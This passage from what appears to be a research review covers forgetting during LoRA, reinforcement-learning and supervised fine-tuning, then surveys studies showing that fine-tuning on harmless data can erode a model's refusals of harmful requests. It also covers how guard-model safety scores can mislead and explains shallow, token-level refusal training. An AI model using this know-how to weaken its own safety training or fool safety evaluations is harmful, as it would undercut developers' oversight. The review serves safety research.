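| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except for the 50.9, which is for rank 64. The learning and general scores in a row may come from different points in training. LoRA kept much more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any more after mathematics. When Biderman and colleagues compared models that had learned the same amount, LoRA seemed to offer a better trade-off than full fine-tuning for code, but a worse one for mathematics. The paper's title fairly summarises the averages, but it doesn't mean that LoRA forgets less for the same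 amount of learning.

A weakness of this comparison is that it used only one learning rate for each method, the one that gave the best score on the new skill. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced the pattern under that rule, but when the researchers tried many rates, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on both learning and forgetting. This result depended on using the same optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining. However, their test on a model of ordinary size used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning preferable. In RoBERTa, by contrast, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well.

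LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning in many ordinary uses. Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each setup, and found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, when it adapted only the attention matrices, and in some cases when the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) was large. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries to solve problems and gets a reward for success, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. They argue that each attempt provides only about one bit of information, right or wrong, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, which a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million parameters, has room to store.

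Those experiments measured learning, but they also matter for forgetting. If a LoRA sometimes preserves more of the base model's abilities because it has learned less, that advantage should shrink as developers get better at training LoRAs. A low rank also doesn't guarantee that those abilities survive. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a model trained with a rank-8 LoRA lost more performance on two difficult coding tests than a fully fine-tuned one after nine passes through the data.

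### Reinforcement learning and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

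They explain this by how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over questions *x* from that task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly in a short form with probability 0.6, correctly in a long form with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms, so it might change these probabilities to 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02, which keeps the ratio of short to long correct answers at six to one. Supervised training on long answers might change them to 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. Both tuned models are right 98% of the time, but the divergence from the base model is 0.58 after reinforcement learning and 2.63 after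 supervised training.

In a small image-classification network, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would minimise the divergence in the small network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers the model learns to give rather than from the algorithm itself.

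Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own answers, and it usually penalises wrong answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues varied these two features separately, training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding penalties to training on outside examples hardly helped. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this explanation with a simple mathematical model, in which fitting the style of the demonstrations can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even when every demonstration is correct. The proof covers only a linear classifier that outputs one token.

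The divergence does not always predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six training runs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect such exceptions. It proves that staying close to the old model on the old task's data limits forgetting of that task, whereas staying close on the new task's data does so only if the two kinds of data are similar. For example, a model fine-tuned on chemistry could answer chemistry questions almost as it did before, yet respond very differently in French.

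Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent all forgetting, even in the subject a model is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test problems during training on mathematics, coding and other tasks, and found that models lost the ability to solve some problems while improving overall. Replaying earlier successful solutions reduced this forgetting.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that supervised training often looks bad because researchers choose its settings for the new task alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools at two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B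 on general knowledge questions, a gentler supervised run matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports two supervised runs that scored similarly on a mathematics competition, at 22.1% and 21.3%, but differed on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The first run cut the model's IFEval score from 73.9% to 54.4%, while the second, which used a quarter of the learning rate, scored 68.9%.

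These results weaken the claim that a model must train on its own answers (on-policy training) to avoid forgetting. They fit the idea that distance from the base model matters, since gentler training normally moves the model less. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct one. This method was less sensitive to the choice of settings, but the model could still forget badly. On-policy training may therefore be a safer default for a developer who can't test many settings, even if careful supervised training can do about as well.

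### Losses and gains outside the task

Common methods can still cause large losses. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised training lowered general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average, including losses in instruction following and in understanding languages other than English. One of the paper's tests combines old and new abilities, for example by asking for the solution to a mathematics problem in only lowercase letters. A model that has become better at mathematics can still fail this test. The scores on other languages could have fallen partly because the models had started answering in English.

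Training on one kind of reasoning can also improve others. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained-only model, on worked mathematical reasoning. The model improved at mathematics, and its scores also rose from 61.8% to 69.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and from 37.5% to 42.2% on a coding test. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. Training at a fifth of the learning rate lowered IFEval further. After one pass through the data at that rate, MMLU-Pro was at 58.6% and IFEval at 40.5%. A second pass raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4% but IFEval only to 41.6%, so a lower learning rate doesn't always protect old abilities.

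Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, try to limit side effects by choosing the training examples. The developer supplies a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. For a small weight change Δθ, the method looks for the greatest improvement on the new task within a fixed budget ρ for change on the reference set:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho$$

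Here *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss, and the matrix *F* measures how strongly each direction of weight change affects the model's answers on the reference set. The size of Δθ is also limited. SAFE-DRIFT then picks examples whose combined effect is close to the best allowed Δθ. If one direction affects the reference answers 25 times as strongly as another, the method avoids it unless it is especially useful for the new task.

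The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs, for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with LoRA. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training data | Test | Random examples | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Medical exam (target) | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Medical questions | TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −3.8 |
| Empathetic conversations | GSM8K | +6.4 | +8.4 |
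| Empathetic conversations | MMLU | +3.0 | +4.4 |

In the medical experiment, most of SAFE-DRIFT's apparent protection may come from the model learning less. TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2.5 points for every point gained on the medical exam with SAFE-DRIFT, and by about 2.1 with random selection. In a third experiment, training on code raised a stereotyping score by 0.1 points with SAFE-DRIFT and by 0.5 to 1.2 points with the other selection methods. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 to 0.7 points, so three runs per method are too few to be sure of the ranking.

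Surprisingly, training on empathetic conversations improved the model's mathematics scores. Jung and colleagues suggest that emotional support draws on the same broad knowledge and reasoning as the other tests. The training may also have changed how the model lays out its answers, making correct ones easier for the scoring program to recognise. In that case, the base model already had the ability, but the format of its answers hid it from the scoring program. Marking the base model's answers by hand would help decide between these explanations.

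Developers can also protect old abilities by continuing to train them during fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA training in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its remedy penalises KL divergence from the base model and uses approximate replay, which mixes in data as a substitute for the model's earlier training data. With a weak penalty, the models learned the new task as well as before and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times as strong removed almost all the forgetting, but the models learned the new task slightly less well.

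## Whether safety training survives fine-tuning on harmless data

Refusing harmful requests is a propensity, so a fine-tuned model can stop refusing without losing any ability that ordinary benchmarks measure. Developers who fine-tune a chat model usually rely on its existing safety training. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety assessments typically cover only base models, on the implicit assumption that safety survives later training.

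### The argument for inheritance

Written out, the reasoning behind this practice is roughly as follows:

1. The base model passed its safety tests.
2. The new training data contain nothing harmful.
3. The new task has nothing to do with safety.
4. Therefore the fine-tuned model is as safe as its base.

Using harmless data doesn't guarantee that safety training survives fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change behaviour that the data aren't about. For example, training on empathetic conversations changed a model's mathematics scores. The loss function neither rewards nor penalises answering harmful requests, so it doesn't determine whether the model will still refuse them.

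The claim that safety training survives fine-tuning on harmless data could be about every harmless fine-tune, the average one, or what a developer may assume before testing. One fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals disproves the claim about every fine-tune, but doesn't show what happens on average. What a developer may assume depends on how often models lose refusals, how many they lose, and whether anything known in advance predicts the loss.

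### Ordinary instruction data

The first clear counterexamples came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through the public instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They fully fine-tuned Llama with the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5.

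They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, and GPT-4 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies rated 5.

| Base model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
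| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. The figures don't count partly harmful replies, those rated 2 to 4. The worst of the five models received the top harmfulness rating on less than a third of the requests. Harmless data had weakened its safety training without removing it, whereas deliberately harmful data removed most of it in the same study.

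How much safety the model lost depended on the training settings. Llama generally became more harmful when Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official recipe recommends. More passes over the data did not necessarily make it more harmful. They suggest this is because a model that overfits the training data also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

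The loss of safety also varied across the eleven categories. In both models and with every dataset, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were more likely than others to get harmful answers after fine-tuning. A base model can therefore have a good average safety score even though its safety training is fragile in some categories.

A defender of the inheritance argument could fairly reply to these results that Alpaca and Dolly consist of examples of doing what the user asks, which may be related to refusing. The experiments would then not meet the argument's premise that the task has nothing to do with safety, and the argument could still hold for narrower tasks such as mathematics or medical questions.

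### Four base models and four methods

In a much larger test, Taraghi and colleagues used four parameter-efficient methods (LoRA, IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning) to train 264 models from four instruction-tuned bases (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B). Each combination of base model and method had up to six training setups, with three runs of each. Each run used about 20,800 examples from either UltraChat or UltraFeedback, two cleaned conversation datasets. Some setups used supervised training, and others used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

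The analysis covered 235 models, leaving out ten with numerical errors and the 19 that had become worse at conversation. Each model's safety score was the share of its replies to Qi and colleagues' 330 requests that the guard model Llama Guard 2 judged safe.

Across the 235 models, the score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. This average combines rises and falls, so it can be small even when individual models change a lot. For example, if five models gain 10 points and five lose 15, the average change is −2.5 points, although every model's score has changed by at least 10.

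The effect on safety depended on the tuning method. P-tuning lowered average safety in all eleven categories and prompt tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each raised it in six. The changes also varied more with P-tuning (a standard deviation of 10.9 points) than with IA³ (3.1 points). LoRA rank and prompt length affected the size of the changes but not the general pattern.

One might expect the opposite from methods that leave the weights alone, but the methods' different starting points may partly explain the result. LoRA and IA³ start with exactly the base model's behaviour, whereas a soft prompt changes the input from the first step. Four of the six setups also used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for adapters, so some of the adapters may have stayed close to the base model. Taraghi and colleagues call for tests of other ways to initialise soft prompts.

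The base model mattered at least as much. Gemma was the only model whose average safety fell significantly, and it became less safe in all eleven categories. Qwen improved slightly and Llama changed little. Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. LoRA and IA³ often made it safer, while P-tuning caused some of the largest drops in the study. Mistral started at only 55%, so its score had room to rise or fall.

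Starting scores may also explain why results differed by category. Child abuse content and adult content, two of the categories with the largest losses, were among the safest to begin with, and malware was the only category with a significant improvement. The four base models averaged 98% on child abuse content, where the score could hardly rise, and 68% on malware, with Mistral at 13%. Qi and colleagues had found malware especially fragile, but in two models that gave almost no highly harmful replies before fine-tuning.

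The dataset, the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice between supervised training and DPO had no consistent effect on average safety. In a smaller extension, the researchers trained 96 more models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. These models were significantly less safe than the base models, but their drop in safety did not differ significantly from that of conversational models trained with matching settings. The lack of a significant average change in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that conversational data are harmless.

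Taraghi and colleagues also measured fairness, using questions that invite a stereotyped answer. One describes a boy and a girl who stay behind after a mathematics lesson and asks which of them is bad at mathematics. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on such questions. Among the models fine-tuned from Llama, a quarter lost at least 30 points, even though Llama's refusals had held up well. A fine-tuned model can therefore keep one part of its base model's safety training and lose another.

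### Specialised data

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the defender's reply in *SafeTune*, because they used narrower tasks alongside Dolly. They trained each model with LoRA for one pass through harmless data, then averaged its refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows each base model's average refusal rate (%) and the change after fine-tuning (percentage points).

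| Base model | Before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their base models, and the other one did not change. The mathematics results fit the inheritance argument fairly well, and the large drop in refusals after training on Dolly fits the idea that general instructions are a special case. But training on law or medicine also caused large drops, though neither subject has an obvious connection with refusing. After training on code, Qwen refused almost as often as before, while Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals, so the topic of the data is not enough to predict the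 outcome.

Choosing the model that refuses the most harmful requests before fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee the highest refusal rate afterwards. Qwen refused the fewest of the four models before fine-tuning, but after training on code it refused the most, at 65.2%, compared with 51.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, 47.2% for Gemma and 13.6% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Testing a model on its new task doesn't reveal the loss of safety either. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam stayed at the base model's level, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, one of the seven sets, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

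Sometimes general safety tests miss the problem as well. Another case study trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to make it break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Seth and colleagues call this a collapse, but the base model already did badly on these prompts. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so there may have been only 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased justifications, from 16 replies to 23 on the same assumption, is more convincing.

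Studies of published medical models have found both gains and losses in safety after fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn Japanese conversations, with higher scores for safer replies. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and its medical fine-tune II-Medical-8B scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter versions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a consistent improvement in the medical model UltraMedical but losses in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. MedGemma's safety improved or worsened depending on the model's size.

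In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan and colleagues found the same disagreement on a larger scale. They analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and models they had adapted themselves under controlled conditions. Fine-tuning on harmless data often raised a model's score on one safety benchmark and lowered it on another. If scores on two reasonable benchmarks move in opposite directions, whether the model is as safe as its base depends on which benchmark is used.

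Real business data can also be harder to classify as harmless than public datasets. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 pairs of customer support messages from a booking service. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base models gave clear, high-quality refusals 42.6% of the time on average. After fine-tuning, that rate fell to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal information. A developer might reasonably call such messages harmless, since none of them asks for anything dangerous.

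### The language of training and testing

The studies so far mostly tested one language at a time, and most used English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied both the language of the training data and the language of the harmful requests. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples with help from Google's Gemini, checked them by hand for anything related to safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with LoRA. They evaluated 357 models in total, including the six original models and versions trained with different seeds, training lengths and settings.

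The results differed greatly between models trained on the same content. Gemma-3-1B originally complied with 30.2% of the harmful requests in English. After one pass through the examples, this rose to 65.5% with English data, 72.0% with Portuguese data and 76.8% with Hindi data. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, 72.5% and 36.5% respectively. Qwen also complied less often with harmless requests, so it may have become less capable rather than safer.

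A safety test in one language can miss changes in another. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B in English, its behaviour in English barely changed, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it refuse more in English. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the base model had.

Most of the models started with lower compliance in the other languages than in English. Part of the rise may therefore reflect better command of the language, because a model that writes poor Portuguese can't give much help in it, even with harmful requests. But general ability doesn't explain the pattern as a whole, because compliance rose both in some models whose general knowledge, measured on a short version of MMLU, improved and in some whose knowledge declined.

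The main experiments also used strong updates, with α set to 8*r*, so γ was 8. The researchers repeated some of them with γ at 2. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English then rose from 30.2% to 44.1% with English data, 36.8% with Portuguese and 44.8% with Hindi. The weaker updates still increased compliance, but by much less. With Portuguese data, the rise shrank from about 42 points to under 7.

The translations add further uncertainty. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. For tests in languages other than English, the researchers also translated the models' replies into English before an automated judge scored them.

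### Random variation

All these findings depend on safety scores, which small changes in procedure can shift. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser et al. (2025) found surprising variance in safety results even after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, also had a substantial effect.

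This matters for Seth and colleagues' results because each figure comes from a single run. Five of their 16 changes (the four for mathematics and Qwen's for code) were smaller than six points, so chance could explain them. The other eleven changes were losses of at least 15.7 points, which are much less likely to be due to chance. The exact ranking of the models is less certain, but Llama-3.2-3B's loss of 64.5 points on code is far too large for the random seed to explain.

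Taraghi and colleagues trained every configuration three times, and Hawkins and colleagues used three seeds per language. Averaging over these runs makes their results steadier, but a developer deploys a single model. If results vary widely between runs, a method with a small average loss of safety can still produce an unsafe model.

### Incoherent answers and disagreeing judges

A larger problem is that a score can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often pick training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer would keep the version that does best on the new task. They trained four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, using several settings and up to five passes through the data, then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests.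 The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful, before training and in the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Base model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True/false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
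| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are misleading. The answers in that dataset are single letters, and many of the fine-tuned models also answered harmful requests with a single letter. A reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions neither refuses nor helps, but Llama Guard classified many such replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute this to Llama Guard's lack of exposure to such exchanges. They recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies as well as their safety, because a very high value suggests that the replies are incoherent.

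The reasoning tasks required full sentences, so incoherence is less of a concern there. Qwen3-4B improved greatly on those tasks, but no other change was bigger than two points. This is some of the best evidence for inheritance, and it is consistent with the small effect of mathematics in Seth and colleagues' table.

The number of passes through the training data may also explain part of the difference from more alarming studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while task accuracy kept improving. They do not know why harmfulness fell. Qi and colleagues' main results on harmless data, Seth and colleagues' 16 models and the figures above from Hawkins and colleagues all come from a single pass. Hawkins and colleagues focused on single-pass models because those changed most. Developers who train for longer may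 therefore see smaller losses of safety, although Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent difference between one pass and five.

The studies also differ in whether they measure refusals or harm. After training on Alpaca, the models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment complied with harmful requests more often than they gave answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A model can respond to a question about a crime with general information and a warning, which is not a refusal but may be safe. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance often rose between the first and fifth pass while harmfulness fell. The difference in measures could explain some of the gap between Seth and colleagues, who counted refusals and found large losses, and Taraghi and colleagues, who counted safe replies and found a small average change.

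The choice of test questions can also reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than its base model on the SORRY-Bench requests but more harmful on those in BeaverTails-Intent. Seth and colleagues' medical fine-tune of the same model refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests.

### Checking a guard model against human readers

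Incoherent replies are easy to spot, but a guard model could also misjudge fluent ones. If it made the same mistakes on replies from before and after fine-tuning, they would largely cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. But if fine-tuning changes the model's style in a way that affects the guard model's judgements, the difference between the scores will partly reflect the guard model's mistakes.

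In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested with human readers whether safety training survives fine-tuning on harmless data. They used LoRA to train Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave the base and fine-tuned models 291 harmful requests in each of several languages. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2% of the base model's Korean replies and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's, averaged over three seeds. The English rate hardly changed. Removing all the Korean training data made no detectable difference to the Korean result, so flaws in those examples can't be the main cause.

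Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read replies from one of the seeds without knowing which model had written them. They found increases in unsafe replies of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the guard at that seed. The increase was therefore real, but about 40% to 75% as large as the guard measured. One of the researchers had also read replies this way and detected no increase, so human readers disagree about how much safety the model lost.

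Nikkumbh and colleagues also gave the models harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share of Korean replies flagged by the guard rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning. If this rise were due only to the replies' new style, the true increase on harmful requests would be about 7.2 points instead of 12.7. But a model that refuses less often will also answer more of these borderline requests, and nobody read the answers to see whether any deserved a flag. The 5.5 points are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the guard's error.

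The result was less certain for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of Korean replies that the guard marked as unsafe rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, a larger increase than in Tiny Aya, but only two of the four readers detected a rise. The first reader marked 83 of the base model's 150 replies as unsafe and 84 of the fine-tuned model's 150. Nikkumbh and colleagues consider the rise in Granite likely but not established.

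### Whether any change of the same size would do

The study of Tiny Aya also found that the loss of refusals depended on what the model learned from the harmless data, and not only on how far its weights moved. The researchers replaced the trained LoRA update with random updates of the same size in every part of the model. The share of flagged Korean replies changed by +0.3 percentage points with one random update and −0.3 with another, compared with +14.1 for the trained update. This is evidence against the explanation that refusals are so delicate that any change to the weights will damage them.

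This control used only two random updates and one seed. Updates of equal size can also have very different effects on a model, as the comparison of concentrated and spread-out LoRA updates showed, so the random updates may have barely changed the model's answers to any prompt. The experiment rules out the size of the weight change as a sufficient cause, but it does not rule out the size of the change in behaviour.

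General damage to the model could also explain the rise in flagged replies, since the main fine-tune lowered Tiny Aya's instruction-following score from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers applied only a quarter of the update, they detected no loss on that scale, but the flagged rate still rose by 4.0 points. They also trained the model to summarise news articles. Its summaries improved by 8.2 points on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, partly because they became shorter, while the rate of flagged Korean replies rose by 4.5 points. A fine-tune can therefore succeed at its own task and still weaken refusals, although the model's general score fell here too, so some damage may have contributed.

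### The claim that survives

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe than its base. This happened to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 with general instruction data, and it has also happened with law, medicine and code, tasks that have no apparent connection with safety. Neither errors by judges nor random variation can explain all of these losses, because independent readers confirmed a smaller loss in Tiny Aya, and many of the other losses are too large to be random.

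These studies can't settle the claim about the average fine-tune. Taraghi and colleagues' 235 models lost 2.58 points on average, while the 16 in Seth and colleagues' table lost 23.5. The difference comes from the choice of models, methods, data and measures, and neither collection is a representative sample of the fine-tunes people use. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Some medical models, many of the LoRA and IA³ versions of Mistral, and Qwen3-4B after mathematics training became safer by the researchers' measures.

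The evidence supports a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on harmless data usually leaves part of the base model's safety training in place and can leave nearly all of it. Fifteen of Seth and colleagues' 16 models still refused at least a third of harmful requests, and mathematics training had little effect on refusals in any of the four base models. But the original argument's three premises held both for the coding fine-tune that lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 0.3 points and for the one that lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 64.5, so a developer can't use them to predict which will happen.

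## Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless data can weaken refusals, and some of them can be true together. A good explanation should account for the large differences between models trained on the same examples. It should also predict what happens when someone changes the training examples, the learning rate or one part of the network.

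### The opening words of an answer

The opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. After "I'm sorry, but" a refusal is likely, and after "Sure, here is" it is not. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training acts mostly on these first few tokens. It teaches the model to open with a refusal, but does much less to make it stop once it has started to help. The chance of a harmful answer is then roughly

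$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose a model starts to comply with 1% of harmful requests and completes 80% of the harmful answers it starts. Its harmful compliance rate is then 0.8%. Almost all the answers in instruction data begin by giving the user what they asked for. If training on this data makes the model start to comply with 50% of harmful requests, the rate rises to 40%, even though the model still completes 80% of the harmful answers it starts.

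If this is right, making a fine-tuned model start its answers with a refusal should bring back most of its refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one given extra safety training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither version complied with any harmful test request before full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Afterwards, they complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of the requests, respectively. These rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1% when every answer had to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

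The opening therefore matters a lot, but the first model still gave harmful answers to a third of the requests after apologising, so its loss of safety wasn't limited to the first few words. The test also lacks a control. Even a model that has only been pretrained has been trained on many sentences that begin with "I'm sorry" and then decline something, so part of the effect may not come from safety training that survived fine-tuning.

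Another prediction is that safety training will better withstand fine-tuning if it reaches further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that developers can change this depth, which it measures by how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 when the training examples were presented in stages. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer. But these attacks don't change the weights, so the more relevant test would be to fine-tune both kinds of model on the same harmless data.

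Even a model with shallow refusals can apparently have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer, and still carry on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserts it partway through an answer, and reads the activations at the marker. These activations distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. Activations at ordinary answer tokens give a much weaker signal.

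### Examples that pull against safety

A second explanation blames particular training examples. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g* be the gradient for a harmless example and *s* the gradient of the loss on refusals. A small training step with learning rate η changes the loss on refusals by about

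$$\Delta L_{\text{refusal}} \approx -\eta\, g \cdot s$$

If the gradient of the loss on a training example, *g*, is (2, −1) and the gradient of the refusal loss, *s*, is (0, 1), then *g*·*s* is −1, and a training step on that example with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the refusal loss by about 0.01. Researchers call this gradient conflict. An example with no harmful content can cause it if learning the example and keeping refusals require opposite changes to some of the same weights.

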